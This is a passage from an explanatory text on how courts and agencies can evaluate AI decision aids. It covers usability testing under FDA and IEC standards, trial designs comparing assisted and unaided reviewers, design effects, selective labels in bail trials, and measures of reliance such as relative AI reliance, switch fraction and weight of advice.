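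The formula assumes that p is known and the same for every participant, and that one person's experience does not affect another's. If we use it to estimate the share of all problems that a test will find, we also assume that every problem is equally easy to encounter. FDA points out that such assumptions do not hold in practice. Suppose half the problems have a p of 0.52 and the other half a p of 0.10. The average is still 0.31, but five users will find about 97% of the easy problems and 41% of the hard ones, or 69% overall instead of 84%. The formula also assumes that the test includes the situation that causes the problem and that the observer recognizes the problem. For example, if none of the test files has an unreadable page, even a test with a hundred participants will not show how reviewers handle one.

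FDA cites an experiment by Faulkner (2003) with 60 users of one program. She drew 100 samples of each size and counted how many of the known problems each sample would have found. Groups of five found 86% on average, but the worst group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average, and the worst found 90%. This is the main evidence behind FDA's minimum of 15 participants for a validation, but it comes from a single program, and some devices may need more participants.

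Evaluators can't use any of this to work out how many people they need for a test of utility. The formula gives the chance of seeing a problem at least once, while a test of utility has to estimate how much better or worse decisions become. If 3 of 15 reviewers accept a wrong finding, the designers know the problem exists and can ask why, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 48%. If the test includes no unaided reviewers, evaluators also can't tell how many would have made the same mistake without the tool.

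### Questionnaires about usability and workload

Evaluators often finish a session with a questionnaire. The most familiar is the System Usability Scale (SUS), in which participants rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Positive statements, such as that the system was easy to use, alternate with negative ones, such as that it was needlessly complex. To score the answers:

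- For each positive statement, subtract 1 from the rating.
- For each negative statement, subtract the rating from 5.
- Add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5.

If a reviewer gives every positive statement a 4 and every negative one a 2, the tool gets 3 points for each of the ten statements. Multiplying the total of 30 by 2.5 gives a score of 75. Scores range from 0 to 100, but a 75 doesn't mean that the tool is 75% usable or that the reviewer completed 75% of the tasks. Usability researchers commonly treat a score of about 68 as average.

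The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding the work felt. Participants rate six aspects of it from 0 to 100. High numbers are bad, even for "performance", where 0 means perfect success. In the original version, participants also compare the six aspects two at a time and choose which contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times they choose an aspect becomes its weight. One reviewer's answers might be:

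| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |

The weighted score is 940 / 15, or about 63. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 48. Evaluators therefore need to use the same version when comparing two designs.

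Evaluators can use these scales to find out whether reviewers find one design more tiring than another, but not which button caused the trouble. *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot* describes a study that sensibly combined both questionnaires with observation of use errors. Neither scale measures whether reviewers' decisions were right or how much they relied on the tool. Workload might drop because the tool has taken over some tedious searching, or because reviewers have stopped checking its findings.

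### Who counts as a representative user

Participants in a validation should resemble the people who will use the tool at work. The FDA treats two groups of users as distinct if they perform different tasks or their backgrounds affect how they use the device, and recommends at least 15 participants from each group. If research attorneys check the findings in a debt case and judges then read them on a different screen, the court should test both groups.

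Law students are easier to recruit than court attorneys and can be useful in early tests. If four out of five students cannot find the button for rejecting a finding, attorneys will probably struggle too. But students haven't developed the habits of the job. An experienced attorney may know where creditors tend to hide a weak date, or she may habitually skip that page. Experts may catch more of the tool's errors than students do, or fewer. The California experiment tested only students, so it cannot show which is true.

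A test should include some new employees, because they are real users. But testing only new employees would miss the problems of people who have to unlearn an old system.

Relying on enthusiasts is a less obvious risk. Offices often pilot a new tool with volunteers, who tend to like technology and may have helped design the product. They tolerate awkward screens, and some already know how to navigate them. Evaluators should also invite sceptics, occasional users, and people who rely on a screen reader or have trouble telling red from green. The FDA excludes a manufacturer's own employees from the validation except in the rare case where they are the only users.

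If an agency wants 15 participants but has only six caseworkers, it can test all six and look for others in similar offices. If it tests only those six, it has a 47% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in ten, so it should plan to keep looking for problems after the tool goes into use.

### What carries over from medical devices

FDA's guidance is a recommendation, not a law, but the agency reviews the test results for some devices before they reach the market. Since August 2026, it has sorted applications into three categories. Fiala and Maiorana explain that a manufacturer must decide whether a new device has critical tasks, or whether a change to an existing device affects them. If so, and if the interface is complex or has a history of use errors, FDA generally expects a full report with the risk analysis and validation results. For simpler cases, it asks for a written rationale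 or a short summary.

The international standard IEC 62366-1, published as IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), has similar content. Manufacturers must describe the users and their surroundings, identify situations in which a use error could cause harm, and test the finished interface in the most serious of them. They must also find the cause of any error that could create a hazard and keep records of the process. The nurses' study cites this standard for its minimum of 15 participants, but that number comes from the FDA. The original text, IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), sets no minimum.

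Courts and agencies can adopt the risk analysis, the critical tasks, the separate user groups and the records almost unchanged. They mainly need to broaden the definition of serious harm to include an unlawful judgment, a lost home or a refused asylum claim as well as physical injury.

Other parts of the IEC standard fit AI findings less well. The standard covers usability only as it affects safety, so a tool could comply and still waste hours of a reviewer's time. The 2015 text also classifies deliberately ignoring a correct procedure that the participant understands as "abnormal use", and it doesn't require the manufacturer to reduce that risk. This could exclude the attorney who knew how to check the payment date but felt she had no time. For a court, her behavior is among the most important things a test can reveal.

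Updates to the AI model are another difficulty. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract: if the manufacturer changes only the detection algorithm, and the interface, users and training stay the same, the FDA asks for a brief summary and no new usability data. That may be reasonable for a tool that only marks a spot on an image, but an update to the debt assistant could expose reviewers to a kind of error they have never had to catch. For example, the old version might leave the payment date blank when its confidence was low, while the new version fills in a plausible guess on the same screen. After such an update, the court should at least repeat the tasks that involve wrong and missing findings.

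## Comparing reviewers with and without the tool

Reviewers who can operate a tool without trouble may still decide no better with it. To find out, evaluators have to compare assisted decisions with unaided ones. Suppose the Los Angeles court wants to try the debt assistant on 20 attorneys. It could arrange the comparison in several ways:

| Design | What the attorneys do |
|---|---|
| Separate groups | Ten always see the findings and ten never do |
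| Crossover | Each decides half the cases with findings and half without, then swaps the halves some weeks later |
| Multi-reader multi-case | All 20 judge the same cases, both with and without findings |
| Sequential | Each decides a case, then sees the findings and may change her answer |
| Case by case | A random draw determines, for each new case, whether the attorney sees findings |

These designs can overlap. A crossover in which everyone judges the same cases, for example, is also a multi-reader multi-case study.

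Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials published since 2023. In 124 of them, researchers randomized people into separate groups, and in 65 they used a crossover. In 52 they randomized individual decisions, and in 21 everyone did each task first without the tool and then with it. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used made-up cases. (An AI tool did the searching and screening, and one person corrected the data it extracted, so the counts are approximate.)

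### Separate groups

Using separate groups is the most direct way to test whether to adopt a tool. Attorneys in the unaided group never see its findings, so the tool cannot affect how they work. Those in the assisted group use it throughout, as they would if the court adopted it.

The main drawback of using separate groups is that attorneys differ in skill. If the three best are all assigned to the assisted group, their ability will make the tool look more helpful than it is. Randomization makes either group equally likely to get the stronger attorneys, but with ten people in each group the imbalance can still be large. Evaluators can reduce it by first giving everyone a few cases without the tool, pairing attorneys with similar scores, and randomly assigning one attorney from each pair to use the tool.

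If an assisted attorney tells her unaided colleagues that the tool keeps finding expired debts in the account statements, they may start looking for them too, and the difference between the groups will shrink. Where this is likely, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole sites. The court would then need several courthouses in each group, because any two courthouses differ in many ways besides the tool.

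### Crossover studies

In a crossover, each reviewer is compared with herself, so the study needs fewer reviewers. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* (2023) describes a crossover in which 16 readers each received 30 prostate scans. In the first session they read 15 with AI and 15 without, and four weeks later they swapped the two sets. Because each session included both kinds of reading, practice could not favor either.

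The gap between sessions, called a washout period, gives readers time to forget the cases. Four weeks is common in radiology, but it may be too short for a memorable asylum interview. A washout also does not erase what people have learned. If an attorney has learned from the assistant to look for payment records at the back of the file, she will probably still look there a month later without it. Her unaided score then rises, and the study underestimates the tool's benefit.

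Some researchers put the unaided session first for everyone. The chest X-ray study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023) did so to keep the AI from influencing the unaided readings. But the assisted sessions then always come later, when readers have had more practice with the test, and this can make the tool look better than it is.

### Many reviewers, the same cases

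The multi-reader multi-case study is the usual design for comparing ways of reading medical images. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (2014) describes a fully crossed version, in which every reader judges every case, and a "split-plot" version, in which each group of readers judges a share of the cases.

When many people judge the same cases, evaluators can tell whether a mistake came from a hard case or a weak reviewer. If 18 of 20 attorneys miss the same expired debt, the file is probably confusing. If one attorney misses half the expired debts and her colleagues catch them, she is a weak reviewer.

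The design takes a lot of expert time. If 20 attorneys judge 100 cases both with and without findings, they make 4,000 decisions, which takes about 267 hours at four minutes each. The cases also have to be closed, since a live case needs a single decision. Reviewers who know that nothing depends on their answers may be less careful than usual, or more careful because someone is watching.

### Deciding first, then seeing the findings

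A sequential study is quick, because it needs no second session, and it shows which answers changed after the reviewer saw the findings. But it only tests reviewers who give an answer before they see the findings. If the court plans to display the findings as soon as an attorney opens the file, a sequential study could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether they help.

*Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) compared the two arrangements using an early AI system for breast ultrasound. Three radiologists rated each of 500 lesions, then saw the AI's score and rated the lesion again. Four weeks later they rated 450 of the lesions with the score visible from the start. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher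 rating than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Radiologist | Unaided | Score shown after a first rating | Score shown from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

All three gains were statistically significant when the score was visible from the start, but none was significant in the sequential readings. The researchers suspect that radiologists who had already formed an opinion were reluctant to give it up. However, the sequential readings always came first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The study also had only three readers, and some of the researchers worked for Koios Medical, which sells such systems.

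A sequential study also gives people a second look at the case, which can change their answers even without a tool. Four weeks later, Barinov and colleagues had the radiologists rate 50 of the lesions again, without the AI score. The correlation between their old and new ratings was only 0.53 to 0.60, where 1 would mean they ranked the lesions in the same order both times. Evaluators can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of a second look by asking some reviewers to reconsider their answers without seeing the tool's findings.

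### Randomizing case by case

Case-by-case randomization works well for live cases. Every attorney reviews some cases with the tool and some without it, so differences in skill largely cancel out. The court can also run the trial for months without asking anyone to do extra work.

Randomly choosing which cases include the tool's findings assumes that seeing findings in one case does not affect decisions in the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is doubtful because people try to be consistent. A judge who sees a risk score for only half the defendants may ignore it in order to treat everyone alike. In one of their models, a judge follows the score only after she has seen it in more than a certain share of her cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half the cases will find no effect,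 even though showing it in every case would change many decisions.

Their models are hypothetical, and nobody knows how common such behavior is. One way to check is to randomize twice. Researchers first randomly assign each judge to see scores in either a quarter or three quarters of their cases, then randomly pick which of that judge's cases show a score. If the score's effect differs between the two groups of judges, it depends on the share of cases with scores.

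Wang and Baiocchi show that case-by-case trials also give biased results when reviewers' reliance on a tool changes as they use it. They propose staggering the dates on which people gain and lose access to the tool, but this requires many participants. In one of their simulations, the staggered design estimated the overall effect more accurately only with more than about 830 decision-makers.

### What the unaided group should have

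In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* (2024), three radiologists looked for tears in the aorta, the body's main artery. In the unaided session, they read the scans in an ordinary queue. In the assisted session, the software flagged suspicious scans and moved them to the top of the list. This is a reasonable test of flagging and reordering together, but it cannot show how much of any difference came from each.

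The debt assistant raises the same difficulty because it divides each case into separate requirements and displays them one at a time. An attorney who has to answer "Is there a sworn declaration?" in every case may catch more defects even if the AI's answer is blank. So the unaided group needs the same checklist, document viewer, training in the law and amount of time. *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* (2023) describes a comparison like this, where the two sessions differed only in whether readers could see the AI's labels and boxes.

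The court will also want to know how the tool compares with current practice, and it can answer both questions by using three groups. If attorneys caught 70% of defects under current practice, 78% with the checklist and 80% with the checklist and the findings, a study without the checklist-only group would credit the AI with a gain of 10 points. The checklist, which costs almost nothing, would account for 8 of those points.

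The comparison should also test simple rules. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what an agency would do without a predictive model. Often it would use manual rules, such as priority categories for housing vouchers. In the debt cases, a clerk could pull every complaint that gives a last payment date more than four years old.

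It is also useful to compare the tool with a second human reviewer. At four minutes each, a second reading of all 30,000 requests would take about 2,000 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time attorney. If a colleague's notes help as much as the AI's findings, the court can choose between them on cost. Evaluators should present both in the same format and could choose not to tell some reviewers which they are reading. As noted earlier, wrong advice can mislead physicians about equally whether they attribute it to a person or to an AI system, so some of the apparent effect of AI may be an effect of advice in general.

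### Scoring the tool alone

Evaluators also need the tool's own score on the same cases, whichever design they choose. In the ultrasound study, the AI alone had an AUC of 0.86, higher than any radiologist reached with its help, so the radiologists did not get its full benefit.

*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), by Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the FDA, explains why the agency often wants software tested both alone and with its users. Once the reference standard exists, testing the software alone is mostly computation, so developers can run it on many cases and compare products. But if a clinician has to interpret the output, the FDA generally requires a study with the software's intended users.

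### Why 600 decisions can count as 245

If 20 reviewers judge 30 cases each, their 600 decisions contain less information than 600 decisions by 600 different people. A careless reviewer is careless in many of her 30 cases, so her later decisions partly repeat the information in her earlier ones.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. An ICC of 0 means that two decisions by the same person are no more alike than two decisions by different people. If each reviewer makes m decisions, the number of decisions needed for a given precision grows by a factor called the design effect:

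design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 30 cases each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. The 600 decisions therefore carry as much information as about 600 / 2.45 = 245 independent ones.

Suppose ten reviewers work with the tool and ten without, and both groups are right about 80% of the time. An analyst who treats all 600 decisions as independent will report a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for the difference between the groups, when the correct margin is about 10 points.

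Extra reviewers help more than extra cases:

| Reviewers | Cases each | Decisions | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 245 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 304 |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 490 |

However many cases they judge, 20 reviewers with this ICC can never provide more than the equivalent of 400 independent decisions (20 / 0.05).

The formula applies to separate groups of reviewers. In a crossover, much of the difference between reviewers cancels out because each person reviews cases both with and without the tool. Reviewers may still differ in how much the tool helps them, so the analysis has to allow for that.

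Judgments of the same case also tend to be similar. If all 20 reviewers judge the same 30 files and one file has a misleading payment date, many of them will make the same mistake. The tool may also happen to be unusually good on those 30 files. Evaluators then need a statistical model that treats both the reviewers and the cases as samples from larger groups, such as a mixed-effects model with a term for each. Barinov and colleagues used a method of this type. In the prostate study, the researchers compared the two ways of reading with a chi-squared test. The ordinary form of that test treats every reading as independent, but the same radiologists had read the same scans twice.

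### When only some outcomes are visible

So far we have assumed that evaluators know the right answer in every case. In live work they often have to wait for an outcome, and the decision itself can hide it. If an agency removes a child from a home, nobody learns what would have happened had the child stayed. Likewise, if a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

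Evaluators cannot tell how well a judge decides by looking only at the defendants the judge released. A judge who releases only the safest defendants will have a low rearrest rate, but may also be jailing many people who would not have been rearrested if released.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to compare assisted and unaided decisions despite the missing outcomes. The comparison is most secure when a random draw determines which cases come with a finding. Without a draw, researchers have to assume that the two groups of cases are alike once they adjust for the facts on record. Here is an invented example from a randomized trial with 1,000 cases in each group:

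| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 180 | 160 | −20 |
| Released, not arrested again | 560 | 530 | −30 |
| Cash bail, so outcome unknown | 260 | 310 | +50 |

Releasing someone who is then arrested again is a false negative, and there are 20 fewer of these with the score. Requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble is a false positive, which nobody can observe directly. But because the draw was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If 30 fewer of them were released with the score, about 30 more must have had to post bail. So the score prevents 20 false negatives and adds about 30 false positives.

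Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false positive is w times as bad as a false negative, the change in total harm is −20 + 30w. When the two are equally bad (w = 1), the score increases total harm by 10. It reduces harm only if w is less than two thirds. Evaluators can report this break-even point and let the court decide which weight is right.

The method gives the difference in mistakes between the groups, but not the total in either. It also assumes that the score affects the defendant's behavior only through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell him about it. A score in one case must not influence decisions in others, an assumption that Raji and Liu question. The method classifies a decision as right or wrong solely by what the defendant would do if released, so it ignores whether bail would have changed his behavior.

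Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder, because the tool never decides a case by itself in such a trial. Cases where the two agree do not affect the comparison, since both are equally right or wrong. When the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended bail, the outcome shows which of them was right. The uncertainty comes from cases where the judge required bail but the tool recommended release. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst possible results for those cases, which gives a range for the difference between the judge and the tool.

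### A trial of risk scores in bail hearings

The researchers applied this method to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment is a fixed formula that rates defendants by their age and criminal history. Together with a second formula, it recommends either cash bail or release on a signature, with no money due. According to Raji and Liu, the trial involved only one judge, who saw the scores in even-numbered cases.

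The published results cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Based on the counts in the 2024 preprint, decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge could not see it and 76% when the judge could, so the judge paid some attention to the scores. But the share of defendants who had to post cash bail stayed at about a quarter, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or the overall error rate.

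The formula alone did worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and would have produced more false positives. For new crimes, the results clearly favor the judge if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that, the range of possible results is too wide to tell which did better. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. A current model might do better, especially if it could read the whole file.

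The researchers present these results as an illustration of their method because the data are incomplete. The trial also had only one judge, so it cannot show how other judges would respond, however many cases it includes.

### Choosing the goal in advance

To test a tool meant to improve decisions, evaluators use a superiority trial and look for evidence that reviewers are more accurate with the tool than without it. If the tool is meant to save time without making decisions worse, they use a non-inferiority trial. They choose the largest loss of accuracy they could accept, called the margin, and look for evidence that the true loss is smaller.

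Suppose the court would accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points in return for faster decisions. The trial might produce any of these 95% confidence intervals for the change in accuracy:

| Change in accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +1 to +5 points | Assisted reviewers are more accurate |
| −1 to +3 points | Accuracy is not unacceptably worse, but may not be better |
| −6 to +4 points | The trial was too small to tell |

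In the last result, the difference is not statistically significant, but a 6-point loss of accuracy is still possible. People often misread this result, and a vendor may say that the tool "does not reduce accuracy".

Narrow margins require very large trials. If both groups are right 80% of the time, evaluators need about 6,300 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-percentage-point loss in accuracy. For a 5-point margin, they need about 1,000 in each group. Courts that cannot run such a large trial should say so, rather than widen the margin to justify a smaller one.

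A non-inferiority trial can also make a tool appear safe if most assisted reviewers ignore its findings, because their accuracy will then match that of the unaided group. Evaluators should therefore record how often reviewers open the findings and check that the tool saves as much time as promised.

Pre-registration means publishing the plan before seeing any results. The plan should name the main outcome, the margin, the number of reviewers and cases, the statistical model, and the rules for excluding data and scoring doubtful cases. Without pre-registration, evaluators who find no gain in accuracy can look at time, then confidence, then serious defects only, and report whichever result looks best.

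### Looking at subgroups

A tool can help in short files and harm in long ones, or help new attorneys and distract experienced ones, without the average showing it. Evaluators should choose in advance a few subgroups to compare. If a tool has no effect and they test ten separate subgroups at the usual 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

Researchers should also test the difference between subgroups directly. Suppose the tool improves the accuracy of experienced attorneys by 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11) and of new attorneys by 4 points (−2 to 10). Only the gain for experienced attorneys is statistically significant, but the two gains differ by just 2 points, with an interval from about −6 to 10. The trial therefore provides no real evidence that the tool's effect depends on experience.

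Most studies have too few reviewers to show much about the effect of experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a crossover study with nine radiologists, three at each of three experience levels. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) had five consultants and two trainees. If one of two trainees is unusually good, the trainee results mostly reflect her skill. A court that needs to know how new attorneys respond to a tool has to recruit enough of them to measure this.

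## Measuring reliance and the quality of decisions

A trial can show that assisted attorneys are more accurate than unaided ones without showing why. They may have become better at spotting defects, or they may just be rejecting more requests. They may also be fixing some of their own mistakes while adopting some of the tool's. A court would respond differently to each, so evaluators need measures that distinguish these cases.

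### Scoring the decisions

Sensitivity is the share of defective cases that reviewers catch, and specificity is the share of sound cases that they let through. Precision is the share of their rejections that are correct. In the earlier example, where 4% of cases were defective, sensitivity was 70%, specificity was 90% and precision was 23%. An attorney who rejected every case would have perfect sensitivity, so evaluators should report these figures together.

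All three count every mistake equally. A severity-weighted error rate gives each mistake points for the harm it does and divides the total by the number of cases. Suppose letting through an expired debt adds 10 points and letting through a wrong address adds 1. Unaided reviewers who miss two expired debts and five wrong addresses in 100 cases score 0.25 points per case. If assisted reviewers miss three expired debts and no wrong addresses, they make fewer mistakes but score 0.30, which is worse. The people who approve the tool have to choose the weights.

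Evaluators should time the whole decision, including the minutes reviewers spend checking findings and undoing mistaken acceptances. A few very long cases can distort an average, so the median is usually a better summary. Reporting cases with wrong findings separately also helps, because if reviewers save as much time on those as on the others, they may not be checking the findings at all.

Confidence is well calibrated if people who say they are 80% sure turn out to be right about 80% of the time. A tool can worsen calibration by making people less accurate without making them less confident. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish physicians and medical students 21 images of children's eardrums. The participants diagnosed every image unaided, then saw the images again in a new order with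 suggestions they believed came from an AI system. One of the researchers had made up the suggestions, 18 of them right and 3 wrong. On the three images with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, but average confidence stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale. We can't convert that scale into percentages, so we don't know whether participants were overconfident to begin with.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

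Reviewers can catch more defects because they have become better at telling defective cases from sound ones, or because they now need less evidence before rejecting a case. Signal detection theory separates the two. It calls the first discrimination (d′) and the second the criterion (c):

d′ = z(share of defective cases rejected) − z(share of sound cases rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of defective cases rejected) + z(share of sound cases rejected)]

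The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that reviewers reject more readily. (The formulas assume that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in sound and defective cases, which is only roughly true in practice.)

Here are invented results for two tools:

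| | Defective cases rejected | Sound cases rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| With tool A | 80% | 17% | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| With tool B | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 |

Both tools raise sensitivity by 10 points, but only tool B makes attorneys better at distinguishing cases with a defect from cases without one. The court could have had much the same result as tool A by telling attorneys to be stricter.

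Accuracy alone may not show the difference. Tool A would raise accuracy from 80% to 81.5% in a test where half the cases are defective, but lower it from about 89% to 83% in ordinary work, where 4% are defective. The criterion can also shift while accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports similar accuracy with two styles of AI support, but users who received recommendations needed less evidence before confirming a suspect.

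The eardrum results look more like tool B. For acute infections, the kind that may call for antibiotics, sensitivity rose from 77% to 86% while the false alarm rate fell slightly, from 18% to 16%. By the formula above, d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.1. The study had no group that looked twice without suggestions, so some of this gain could come from seeing the images a second time.

Evaluators can apply the same formulas to the way reviewers treat findings, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does. The formulas then measure how well a reviewer can tell correct findings from wrong ones, and the criterion is her general readiness to accept findings. If the tool is usually right, a reviewer who simply accepts more findings will score better without having learned to spot its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a case where this may have happened. When the researchers added explanations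 to AI advice, participants' scores for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there was no evidence that explanations helped people distinguish the two.

### What reviewers do with their first answers

The sequential design, in which reviewers answer before they see the findings, allows a closer look at individual decisions. When the first answer and the finding agree, the final answer reveals little about reliance, because the reviewer would probably have given it anyway. The informative cases are those where exactly one of them is right:

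| First answer | Finding | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Right | She used the finding to fix her mistake |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | She rejected a correct finding (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She stood by her own answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She accepted a wrong finding (over-reliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) summarized these four outcomes in two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

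- **Relative AI reliance:** of the decisions that were wrong at first and came with a correct finding, the share that the reviewer corrected.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the decisions that were right at first and came with a wrong finding, the share that the reviewer kept.

Ideally, both ratios would be 100%. A reviewer who accepts every finding scores 100% and 0%, and one who ignores every finding scores 0% and 100%. One who tosses a coin whenever she disagrees with the tool will score about 50% on each. The ratios add up to about 100% in all three cases, so evaluators can use the sum to check whether a reviewer can tell correct findings from wrong ones. She can to some degree if the sum is well above 100%, but not if it is close to 100%.

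The sum is also useful when a design change moves the ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than those who got no explanation. The participants who saw examples seem to have become more willing to accept findings in general.

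### A worked example

Suppose an attorney decides in each of 100 cases whether the debt is recent enough to sue over. After each decision she sees the tool's finding and may change her mind. The tool is right in 85 cases.

| | Tool right (85 cases) | Tool wrong (15 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer is right | 70, and she keeps them all | 8, of which she keeps 3 and changes 5 |
| Her first answer is wrong | 15, of which she corrects 9 | 7, and she corrects none |

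She starts with 78 right answers and ends with 82 (70 + 9 + 3). The tool has helped her, but her total is still below the tool's 85, so this is not complementary performance. In the 15 cases with wrong findings, her right answers fall from 8 to 3.

Her relative AI reliance is 9/15, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 3/8, or 37.5%. When a finding contradicted her, she accepted it 60% of the time if it was correct and 62.5% of the time if it was wrong, so she shows no sign of being able to tell correct findings from wrong ones. Her accuracy rose because the tool was right in 15 of their 23 disagreements.

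The reviewer changed her answer 14 times. She would have finished with 85 right answers if she had accepted all 23 findings that contradicted her, and with 92 if she had accepted only 14 but picked correct ones each time. Most of her loss came from accepting the wrong findings, and much less from accepting too few. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets out a general method for separating these two losses. When the researchers applied it to an earlier experiment with AI explanations, they found that the explanations had not significantly reduced either loss.

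The court can also work out how accurate the tool has to be for this attorney to benefit. For each case with a correct finding, she gains 9/85 of a right answer on average, and for each case with a wrong finding she loses 5/15. If the tool's accuracy is a, the gains and losses cancel when:

(9/85) × a = (5/15) × (1 − a)

This gives an a of about 0.76. If the tool were right in only 76 cases out of 100, she would correct about eight mistakes and make about eight new ones. Below that accuracy, she would be better off without it. The calculation assumes that she keeps treating findings the same way and that the tool's additional errors fall on similar cases. She might well grow suspicious of the tool if it got worse. Still, a drop of nine points is quite possible if, say, a large creditor changes the layout of its statements.

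The results are imprecise, as in any test with few wrong findings. Only 8 of the 100 cases can be used to measure her self-reliance, and the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 8 runs from about 9% to 76%.

No fixed score counts as good enough, either. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the two ratios together produce complementary performance. The attorney's reliance doesn't meet that standard, though the same ratios might meet it with a tool that made its errors on different cases.

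### Agreement is not reliance

At the end of the session, the attorney agrees with the tool in 91 of the 100 cases, but she had already agreed with it in 77 before she saw any findings. Two competent people working independently would also agree most of the time. The final agreement rate therefore doesn't show that she finds the tool useful, as a vendor might claim, or that she is rubber-stamping its findings, as a critic might.

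The switch fraction is a somewhat better measure. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes her answer to match the system's. Here it is 14 out of 23, or 61%. This shows that the findings influenced the reviewer, but it doesn't distinguish her nine corrections from her five new mistakes.

When the finding is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

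weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

If the attorney first calculates that a debtor owes $4,000, the tool calculates $5,000 and she settles on $4,500, the weight of advice is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts had an average weight of 0.51, so they moved about halfway to the AI's estimate. They moved toward it whether this made their estimate better or worse. Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice therefore has to be interpreted alongside the correct answers.

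### Switching in the radiography study

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, measured switching among 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant received three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21, and said whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by the AI's conclusion and confidence level. The researchers deliberately used a model that had performed well in the laboratory but was right in only 12 of these 21 examinations.

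| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Said they changed their mind after the AI's conclusion | 33% | 19% |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The students changed their minds more often than the radiographers, but they gained no more from correct findings and lost more from wrong ones. Judged only by how often they switched, the students would have seemed to be making better use of the tool.

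We should be careful with these numbers because the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant, and over 40% of participants looked at the X-rays on their phones. The accuracy figures are also net changes, so we can't work out the two ratios from them. If four people correct a mistake and four others make a new one, the net change is zero.

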